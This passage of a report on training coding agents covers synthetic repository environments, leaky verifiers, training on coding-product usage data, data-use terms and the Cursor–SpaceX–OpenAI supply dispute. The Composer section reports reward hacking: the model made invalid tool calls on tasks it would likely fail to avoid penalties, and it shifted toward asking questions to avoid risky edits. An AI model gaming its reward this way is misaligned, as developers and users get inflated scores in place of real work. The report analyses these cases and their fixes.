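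This produced 4,818 tasks with a median of 79 tests each. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each task three times, then three more if no attempt was perfect. About 11,000 trajectories passed the selection. Doc2Repo, which appears in the next table, is another benchmark of whole projects, with 50 tasks.

| Model | Doc2Repo, before → after | NL2Repo-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
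| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.8% → 47.2% | 4.3% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 43.8% → 50.0% | 23.5% → 27.1% |

DeNovoSWE training raised the older model's score by 41 points, as the first row shows. The newer model scored nearly that high before this training and gained 4 to 6 points from it, so much of the older model's gain came from abilities the newer one already had. The teacher model scored 56.6 percent on Doc2Repo, not far above its best student.

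The tasks also work for reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues trained a model on 3,675 of them with partial rewards and raised its NL2Repo-Bench score from 25.7 to 33.1 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for ordinary GRPO. In the same harness, the newer of Zhao and colleagues' two imitation-trained models scored 29.4 percent.

### The Environment Evolution Loop

Zhao and colleagues left each project's code as they found it. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), published in November, describes a pipeline called RepoFactory that also changes the project to make the task more instructive. Its agents find a Python project, install it in a sandbox without internet access and confirm that its tests pass. They then write a specification and a list of the functions that the tests expect. After that, the Environment Evolution Loop revises the reference code, the specification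 and the tests together to increase

Q = A × C × S

A is validity. It is 1 if the reference code earns full marks and an untouched workspace earns none, and 0 otherwise, so an invalid task always scores zero. C measures how closely the parts of the program depend on one another:

C = R / N²

N is the number of functions, and R counts the ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second through a chain of calls. S measures the amount of work from the lines of code L and the number of outside libraries D:

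S = log₁₀ L + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2

For example, a valid project with 4,000 lines, nine libraries, 200 functions and 1,200 connected pairs has C = 0.03 and S ≈ 2.6, so Q is about 0.08. An agent may revise the project for up to 12 rounds, keeping a revision aimed at C or S only if that number rises and the task remains valid. The calculation takes little computing time because no agent has to attempt the task.

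In a trial on 500 projects, repairs raised the number of valid environments from 169 to 347. The full pipeline produced 10,159 valid environments. Qwen3.8-Max then attempted each one five times, and the selection kept 10,947 trajectories from 5,577 environments. The other 45 percent contributed no trajectories, so training by imitation also leaves out many of the tasks that are too hard or faulty.

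The base model was again Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and training again meant supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the loop | Trained with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.4% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 59.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
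| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 33.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| Average | 45.1% | 51.5% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the environments and the teacher's trajectories. On NL2Repo-Bench, the loop contributed 5.1 of the 22.6 points gained. The model also improved far more at building new projects, which it had been trained to do, than at repairing existing ones. Scores on the three SWE-bench sets, which are closer to Task B, rose by between 1.3 and 6.4 points.

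To test the data itself, the researchers trained the same base model on six open datasets, using the same teacher and about 11,000 trajectories from each. The best of these models scored 25.2 percent on NL2Repo-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, five of the six did worse than the untrained model. These results are strong evidence that the choice of tasks matters, at least for building whole projects. The comparison with DeNovoSWE's 27.1 percent is less clear because RepoFactory had a stronger teacher and a different harness, though both projects used the same base model and a similar number of trajectories.

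### When the tests are weak

A verifier can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and a test suite that ignores time zones could do both in Task B. Because these errors recur whenever the agent writes the same code, rather than at random, training can steadily reinforce the wrong behavior.

Tests that accept wrong solutions are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the tasks examined had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. The paper's own experiment set an upper bound on the average harm such tests did to performance on other problems. The experiment used short exercises, though, so the result may not hold for attempts with hundreds of actions.

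Faulty tasks can also look hard. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) found that faulty tasks were much more common among those its model never solved than among those it often solved. Some descriptions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake from the original code. Removing such tasks before reinforcement learning improved results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual and left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same. Selecting tasks only for their low pass rates would have included many that no agent could fairly solve.

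Reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the verifier without doing the intended task, is hard to prevent because training encourages it. Whenever a shortcut earns a reward, the update makes the agent more likely to use it again, and the training score rises even though the model's real ability may not. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed verifier stays adequate as models improve, so developers have to keep revising it. Xiaomi has a second agent judge four attempts at each task against the task description, and sends the task back for review when that judgement disagrees with the tests. This catches some errors that the tests miss, but the second agent can also be wrong.

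### Can public code replace records of real work?

The case for training on public code is strong. DeepSeek credits essentially all the gains from its latest post-training to better data and environments rather than new algorithms. Public repositories are one of its two sources of coding environments, and RepoFactory used only public projects. Xiaomi's earlier *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved results in mathematics and general reasoning.

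Public datasets are still much smaller than the big developers' collections. In one week in early 2026, DeepSeek's sandboxes used more than 150,000 different workspaces, each with the code and software for a task. That is about 15 times the size of RepoFactory's collection. But the gap is mostly due to computing power, and automatic pipelines could close it.

Differences in kind between training tasks and real work are harder to remove. RepoFactory accepts only Python projects that have fewer than 40,000 lines and need no outside services, while the service in Task B has ten times as much code and a live database. RepoFactory's specifications also have to name every function that the tests call, or correct solutions would fail. A customer who asks for time-zone support doesn't name those functions. A model trained on complete specifications gets little practice at discovering unstated details,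 such as midnight meaning "closed all day", or at realising that it should ask.

Companies also train on data from outside public code, which suggests that public code lacks something useful. DeepSeek also builds coding environments from sessions that employees and outside partners had with its coding agents, filtered for complex tasks and tasks on which the model did badly. Xiaomi collects its employees' everyday requests and licenses tasks from vendors. The Qwen Team trained on users' reactions to its agents and reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including 13.3 points on one. Since those benchmarks are private, outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble the training data.

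Researchers without a coding product can partly imitate the records that such a product collects from its users. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between users and coding agents, to build simulated users for training. A simulated user can change its mind or complain about a result, but it faces no real consequences when the software doesn't work properly.

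None of this evidence shows how much training on real records helps. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equal numbers of tasks, one on tasks from public repositories and the other on tasks from employees' sessions, and compare them on a private codebase that neither had seen. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have the material for such a test, but their reports don't include one.

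## What coding products record, and how developers train on it

DeepSeek and Xiaomi use sessions by their own employees. The owner of a popular coding product can record far more, because its customers produce sessions all day. This usage data includes prompts, code, the agent's actions, and whether users then kept, rewrote or rejected the changes.

### One session, seen by two companies

Suppose a programmer at the booking company gives Task B to an agent in a code editor. One company owns the editor and another supplies the model. The supplier receives whatever the harness puts into the context window, and the editor's owner can also observe what happens outside that window.

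| Event | What the model's supplier sees | What the editor's owner can see |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer asks for time-zone support | The prompt and the code sent with it | The same, plus how the programmer moves around the project |
| The agent searches, edits and runs tests | Every tool call and its result | The same |
| The programmer keeps the booking changes but rejects those to the calendar export | Nothing | Both decisions |
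| The programmer rewrites two lines of billing code by hand | Nothing, unless the agent reads the file again | The old and new lines |
| The programmer writes, "Weekly meetings move by an hour in March" | The complaint | The complaint and the edits that led to it |
| The programmer commits the code, and a colleague later reverts part of it | Nothing | The commit, and the reversal if the colleague uses the same editor |

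The company that supplies the model sees much of a coding session, including test results and users' complaints, because the model needs them to continue. It doesn't see reactions that users don't send to the model, though the coding product can record them. When Claude runs in Claude Code, or an OpenAI model runs in Codex, one company supplies both the model and the product, so it has access to both kinds of data.

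The owner of a coding product receives the prompts whichever model the customer picks. Some Cursor users pay a model's supplier directly with their own API key, but Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says "your requests will still go through our backend".

Coding products vary widely in how much data they collect. Claude Code's routine usage log leaves out code and file paths, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. By contrast, a security researcher found in July 2026 that the terminal tool then called Grok Build was sending whole repositories to its owner's cloud storage. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then, but it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

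### Four uses for one correction

The two rewritten billing lines could become a training example, but they show the right code without the search that would have led the agent to billing. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem for web interfaces. A coding agent revises a finished interface in response to feedback, then works the changes back into the record of how the first model built it. The model can then learn from a complete trajectory that ends in the better version. The dataset is small, with 200 websites and 355 recordings of 24 people using them.

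The owner could also turn the correction into a reward signal, for instance by rewarding the agent for each edit the programmer keeps and penalizing it for each edit the programmer undoes.

The owner could make a new task by saving the repository as it was before the session, along with the original request and a test that only the programmer's version passes. Cursor built its private benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions.

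Corrections also help compare two models on live work. In an A/B test, the product's owner randomly gives some users one version and some the other, then checks which version's edits last longer. This requires many users, but no reference solution or written tests.

### Autocomplete trained on the Tab key

Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab predicts the programmer's next change, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

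0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so the model maximizes its reward by making no suggestion otherwise. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to another part of the code.

GitHub Copilot had used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15 percent. Cursor preferred to change the model that writes the suggestions, since that model already has a detailed representation of the code.

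This method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version's suggestions don't show how users would respond to the current version's. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next update. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates Cursor's new Tab model to September 2025. The model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both changes are relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users got roughly as much help as before with about a fifth fewer interruptions.

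### Composer

Composer is Cursor's series of models for agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March, describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further on code. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to match the most common kinds of request. The model used the same tools as in the product, and Cursor ran a second copy of its servers so that features such as code search would behave as they do for customers.

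Composer 2 also learned to summarize its own history during long attempts. The final reward applied to those summaries as well as to the edits. In Task B, a summary that omitted the rule about midnight would tend to lead to failure, so training would make such summaries less likely.

Cursor added rewards for things that matter to users but that tests don't measure, such as coding style and clear communication. It penalised bad habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. It also charged for effort x, a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns:

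penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The settings k and q control how quickly the penalty for each extra unit of effort falls. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first unit adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds only 0.10. This creates a strong incentive to answer an easy request quickly but little incentive to cut Task B short.

All of that training took place in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also updates Composer from live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for any decline, and releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

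Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users who let Cursor choose their model. With live training, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delays fell by 10.3 percent.

Detecting such small changes requires a lot of usage data. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a Stanford dataset of almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers, 59 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into users' commits. If edits survived at that rate before an update, a relative gain of 2.28 percent would raise the rate to 60.3 percent. An A/B test would need about 21,000 independent edits from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A product whose users made 1,000 edits a day would need six weeks to run that test, while a product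 of Cursor's size could finish it very quickly.

Live training also led to reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor responded by counting those calls as failures.

Another flaw, which was harder to spot, was that the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made and did not penalize it for code it didn't write. Composer therefore began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The team noticed that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward. Some questions are necessary, such as asking about the midnight appointments in Task B, so simply discouraging questions would have been a mistake.

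Jackson and colleagues argue that users make cheating harder to get away with, since people with work to finish are stricter than simulated tests. This is true only of faults that users notice, and they can't see some faults, such as the leak in the shared notes app.

### Grok 4.5

In July 2026, Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit released Grok 4.5, which they had trained together. Cursor reported that the training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" recording how developers and agents work with code and software tools. The data also included research papers and scientific problems. For reinforcement learning, engineers specified hard problems and how to verify the solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested the training environments.

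A trillion tokens would fill 250,000 codebases the size of Task B's, but the amount of distinct text may be much smaller. The harness resends the history at every step, so the model in the earlier 104-step example reads a total of 7.1 million tokens, though the final history is about 120,000 tokens long. The announcement doesn't specify whether the trillions include such repetition.

According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the model solves multistep tasks in less than half the steps that comparable models need. It is unclear how much the Cursor data contributed, because Grok 4.5 differed from Cursor's earlier models in size, training mix and reinforcement learning tasks, and neither company published a version trained without that data. The CursorBench score can't answer this either, because an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data.

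### Who may train on what

Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot all treat individual and business customers differently.

| Product | Individual plans | Business plans | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (now Grok Build) | May train if Privacy Mode is off | Privacy Mode on by default; administrators can enforce it | November 2026 |
| Claude Code | Trains if the user's training setting is on | No training unless the customer opts in | May 2026 |
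| Codex | May train unless the user opts out | No training unless the customer opts in | June 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot | Trains on Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opts out | Business and Enterprise excluded | April 2026 |

Cursor promises in *Privacy and data*, "With Privacy Mode enabled, your code is never used for training." With the mode off, Cursor reserves the right to use "codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets, and other code data and actions". It may also pass prompts to the supplier of a model the user selects, but only for accounts created since 15 October 2025. According to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, in June 2026 Cursor removed an older version of Privacy Mode and began requiring an administrator's consent for models whose suppliers retain data.

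Until August 2025, Anthropic's *Data usage* page ruled out training generative models on feedback from Claude Code users. That month, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave users of the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October 2025 to choose whether their chats and coding sessions could train future models. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if they agree and 30 days if they don't. Anthropic now says, "We will train new models using data from Free, Pro, and Max accounts", provided the setting is on. A user who agrees may contribute an entire conversation, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

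Claude Code sometimes asks users how a session is going and then whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. Anthropic can keep a transcript shared this way for up to six months, but its policy forbids training on it, even though it would be useful training data.

OpenAI may train its models on content from individual users of ChatGPT and Codex, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex has a separate setting for training on "full environments", so someone who opts out in ChatGPT's settings also needs to check the one in Codex. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user gives a reply in it a thumbs-up.

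In the biggest change of 2026, GitHub announced in March that from 24 April it would train on individual Copilot users' data unless they opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). Copilot's terms had previously excluded all plans from training, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026). The data covered includes suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, file names and how users move around a repository. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while somebody is using it.

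A company can also retain data without training on it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives safety as the purpose. After working with more than 100 customers, the company announced a system that stores this data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that, by 23 November, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

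The product's owner may also need permission from the model's supplier. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 forbade customers to train competing models on its outputs, with some exceptions. Under a ban like this, a user's consent wouldn't be enough to let Cursor train Composer on code that a GPT model had written. Cursor's terms may have differed, since large partners can negotiate their own contracts. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was ending supply because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms.

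### What synthetic tasks leave out

One argument for training on usage data is that it captures real users, whom Jackson and colleagues consider much harder to simulate than the computer. In SWE-chat, users pushed back in half of all turns by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or interrupting it. A task built from a public repository has a fixed description and a verifier, but no user to interrupt partway through and explain, for example, that midnight means "closed all day".

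Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks. The median CursorBench task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. This is a reason to prefer real sessions for training over tasks with complete specifications, such as RepoFactory's.

Companies that train on usage data report benefits. After adding data from Microsoft employees, GitHub reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gave no figures. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes the industry's use of feedback as "largely passive and offline". Most developers extract feedback from old logs, so Cursor's five-hour cycle is unusual.

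Outside researchers can now study real sessions too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories, including prompts, replies and tool calls. If sessions averaged 100,000 tokens, the dataset would contain about 2 billion tokens, while Cursor collects billions of tokens for every update. Public sessions also come only from people willing to publish them.

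Cursor's choices suggest that usage data can't replace synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2, mainly to give the model harder problems. Users' requests reflect what they expect an agent to manage, so a model may need synthetic tasks to learn to do more.

### The most useful codebases are mostly off limits

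Even a product with millions of users may give its developer little training data from work like Task B. A company with 400,000 lines of code and paying customers will probably be on a business plan, and all four products exclude business data from training by default. The remaining data comes disproportionately from individuals, whose projects are presumably smaller on average.

Many individuals also opt out. More than half of users had Privacy Mode on, according to an older version of Cursor's security page quoted in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*.

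The owner of a coding product can also learn from it by recording its own engineers' sessions, as Cursor did for CursorBench, or by paying customers for theirs. It can also find out which kinds of request are common and build similar synthetic tasks without copying any customer's code. This may be a large part of what a coding product contributes to training, but the companies' reports don't separate its effect from that of training on the sessions themselves.

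### Long tasks give fewer and later signals

Autocomplete suits this kind of training because each suggestion is short and the user reacts within seconds. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as agents take on longer jobs, users will return only every few hours or less often. They argue that this feedback will be "crisper" because users will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

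A single verdict on a 150-step task doesn't show which step was wrong. GRPO eases this problem by comparing several attempts at the same task, but a customer normally asks for a feature such as time-zone support only once, which leaves no other attempts to compare. Cursor already needs large batches of data because its live feedback is noisy, and long tasks will supply fewer examples per user. However, a customer who interrupts the agent halfway through gives it information about a particular mistake, which a final test result does not.

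Programmers can also accept faulty code. Suppose the programmer accepts the edit for Task B in November, and the fault only shows in March, when the weekly meetings move by an hour. By then, the product may have counted the edit as a success for months, and its developer may have trained on it. Good code can likewise be counted as a failure if a team drops a feature and deletes its code. SWE-chat found that code written by agents introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people, so the fact that code was committed is weak evidence that it is sound.

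Companies can choose better signals. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher acceptance rate and 20 percent more "accepted and retained characters" for the company's completion model. The second measure excludes suggestions that users accept and then delete, but it could favour long-winded code, since a suggestion twice as long counts twice as much if the user keeps it.

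Cursor's A/B test is the closest of these cases to a comparison with and without usage data, because it measured what live training added to Composer 1.5. However, it measured success largely by the kinds of reaction that the training rewarded, mostly in short interactions. It also didn't test whether using the same computing power for more synthetic tasks would have helped as much. The gains of 2 to 3 percent are good evidence that live feedback can make an agent slightly more agreeable to its users, but they provide little evidence about Task B.

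### Strong models without a large product

Moonshot AI and Z.ai own none of the leading coding products, yet their open-weight models did well on public benchmarks in Cursor's tests of March 2026. This suggests that usage data from a major coding product is not essential. The table gives scores in Cursor's harness, with the developer's own figure in brackets where there is one.

| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench | CursorBench |
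|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 73.7% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, on which Cursor built it | 65.1% (73.0%) | 47.3% (50.8%) | 36.0% |
| GLM-5, from Z.ai | 66.9% (73.3%) | 59.6% (56.2%) | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 66.5% (75.1%) | 63.9% |

By the developers' own figures, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored within a point of Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. GLM-5 was also close on Terminal-Bench, but on CursorBench it was almost 19 points behind and Kimi K2.5 was 25 points behind.

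CursorBench draws its tasks from real sessions, so supporters of usage data can argue that it measures what public benchmarks miss. But Cursor also trained Composer 2 in the same harness it used for the test, on tasks meant to resemble its users' requests, so some of the gap may come from practice with Cursor's tools. GPT-5.4 did not have that training and still scored slightly higher than Composer 2, although OpenAI has its own usage data from Codex.

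Xiaomi collected everyday requests from its own employees, so its gains with MiMo-V2.6-Pro are also evidence that a company doesn't need millions of customers' sessions. Employees' requests are still records of real work, so a company may be able to get much of the benefit from a few thousand programmers it employs.

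## The contest over coding products and access to models

If a few thousand employees can supply enough records of real work, usage data alone doesn't explain why SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor in August 2026. The owner of a coding product also gets paying customers, decides which model they see first in the menu, and depends less on other companies. Before the sale, Cursor bought its most important component, the models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sold competing products.

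### Buying from a competitor

OpenAI was an early investor in Cursor and once tried to buy it, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025). By August 2025, Cursor was running up huge bills with Anthropic.

An invented example shows why those bills hurt. Suppose a programmer uses tokens with a list price of $100 in a month, and processing them costs the supplier $40. The supplier can charge $60 for its own coding product and keep $20. An independent product that pays the list price and also charges $60 loses $40. It can negotiate a discount, raise its price, limit heavy users, or send some of their requests to a cheaper model of its own, which is one use for Cursor's Composer. Suppliers don't publish what their tokens cost them, so the real squeeze may have been milder. But Cursor was losing money even as its valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion during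 2025, according to Au Yeung (2025), in *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?*

Bratton reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved "en masse" to Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Sacra estimates in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue in late 2025 and reached $2.5 billion by February. Cursor declared a state of emergency and made training its own model the priority. In March, Fortune (2026) described Cursor as living through every AI startup's nightmare, in which OpenAI or Anthropic releases a directly competing product.

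Cursor still had some power over its suppliers, because it could make another company's model the default and could see which edits users kept. But a supplier could cut an editor's access to its models, as Anthropic had already done to Windsurf.

### Windsurf loses Claude

In May 2025, news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a code editor similar to Cursor, for about $3 billion. Windsurf offered its users several companies' models, and Claude was among the most popular. In early June, Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to seek capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and it told users who wanted the newer Claude 4 models to use their own API keys.

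Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the decision at a TechCrunch conference that week, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time. Both reasons are plausible, since capacity sold to Windsurf would soon have helped OpenAI win over programmers. But Windsurf's customers lost a model because of a purchase OpenAI hadn't yet made.

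OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Its exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July. Google then hired Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a group of researchers in a reported $2.4 billion deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology. Three days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, agreed to buy what remained: the product, the brand, the customers and most of the staff. Windsurf regained access to Claude. Google launched Antigravity that November, with Mohan leading the work.

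Google and Cognition each bought the part of Windsurf that they apparently thought was scarce. Google already had models and computing power, and it paid billions to hire a few dozen people and obtain a licence, without taking on the customers. Cognition had an agent and wanted an editor with users.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it wrote that it had wanted to push training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February and now owned xAI's Colossus data centres. Its Grok models lagged behind competitors' models at writing code, and Cursor could help with that.

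The partnership gave SpaceX an unusual choice between buying Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year and paying $10 billion for the joint work, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Buying Cursor would therefore cost SpaceX only $50 billion more than declining. Cursor dropped talks to raise $2 billion from investors at a valuation above $50 billion.

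The two companies signed a separate agreement on computing power on 19 April, the same day as the option. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* notes that the merger filing mentions this agreement but doesn't disclose its terms. Sacra's analysts interpret it as Cursor getting computing power in exchange for giving xAI developers' edits. This interpretation fits what followed, since the companies trained Grok 4.5 together and released it in July, before the purchase was complete.

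Kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (April 2026), a commentator's essay, makes the best short case for the deal. Cursor could improve its margins by building cheap models, but competing with the best would cost billions of dollars, "if you can even get the compute". SpaceX had the computing power, but its AI research leadership had been, in the essay's words, "entirely hollowed out".

SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, days after its shares began trading. It paid entirely in its own stock. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, explains that the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average price over the seven trading days before completion:

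shares issued = $60 billion / average price

SpaceX would issue 300 million shares at an average price of $200, or 444 million at its debut price of $135. Cursor's owners would get $60 billion worth of stock either way, while SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the risk of a fall in the share price. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was valued at $2.64 trillion that week, so the purchase price was about 2.3 percent of the company's value. That makes the deal look less extravagant than $60 billion in cash would have been.

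The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor told customers that access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train and run models, would bring them more capable models at lower cost. It cited Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early example.

### OpenAI gives notice

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then, including the forthcoming Astra. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI said it had chosen the latest date it could. That date was 90 days after the purchase closed, so the limit was probably 90 days.

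OpenAI gave its history with Musk's companies as the reason. It wrote that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that Astra's abilities gave the company "a new level of accountability" for how customers used the model.

OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly with their own API keys, but those requests would also have passed through Cursor's servers, so the plan would not have stopped SpaceX from seeing what the models wrote. It would have ended the custom contract and made Codex the more convenient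 place to use Astra.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied the next morning that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, according to The State of AI. Truell had good reason to make the loss sound small. The figure also measures traffic rather than customers, so it doesn't show how many programmers the cutoff would affect. It could be 5 percent of them, if those programmers sent all their requests to OpenAI's models, or all of them, if each used the models for one request in twenty, perhaps to check another model's work.

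OpenAI extended the deadline instead of cutting off access to its models. When SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on 30 November, AlternativeTo reported that OpenAI's models were still available with no end date. SpaceX also kept Anthropic's and Google's models. On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that Grok Build now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold.

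OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and that "important technical progress" by the two teams had made it possible. It didn't explain what the protections were. The reversal fits OpenAI's stated reason better than the purely commercial one, since a company trying only to favour Codex would have let the deadline stand. But a commercial motive could also explain the reversal, because a Grok Build user who lost Astra might have switched to Claude in the same menu instead of moving to Codex.

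### Why Anthropic stayed

Anthropic had at least as much reason to distrust SpaceX's AI unit. xAI was building a competitor to Claude, but its programmers relied on Claude, through Cursor, to write code until Anthropic barred them from using it in January 2026, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

By May, Anthropic needed data centres quickly and was renting much of SpaceX's computing capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in revenue and usage but had seen closer to eightyfold. Buying Cursor also gave SpaceX ownership of one of Anthropic's largest sales channels. The State of AI concludes that OpenAI had "a clean exit", whereas Anthropic could hardly enforce its terms against such a partner. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead promised Cursor more capacity for Claude.

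This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Claude probably handled far more of Cursor's traffic than OpenAI's 5 percent, so Anthropic would have lost more revenue than OpenAI by leaving, even if it had rented nothing from SpaceX.

| Date | Supplier | Who lost access, or was about to | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Windsurf, which OpenAI was trying to buy | Access returned after Cognition bought Windsurf |
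| August 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI's staff | Anthropic still allowed benchmarking and safety tests |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | xAI's programmers | Anthropic rented capacity from SpaceX by May |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Cursor, after SpaceX bought it | New agreement on 2 December |

In each case, the customer was a major model developer or a product that such a developer owned or was trying to buy. Cursor competed with Claude Code for more than a year as an independent company without losing access to Claude, and it kept its suppliers even after releasing Composer, a competing model. So offering a rival product, or a modest rival model, doesn't seem to be enough to provoke a cutoff. These are only four cases, though, and suppliers can also hurt a competitor less visibly, through prices, usage limits or late access to new models.

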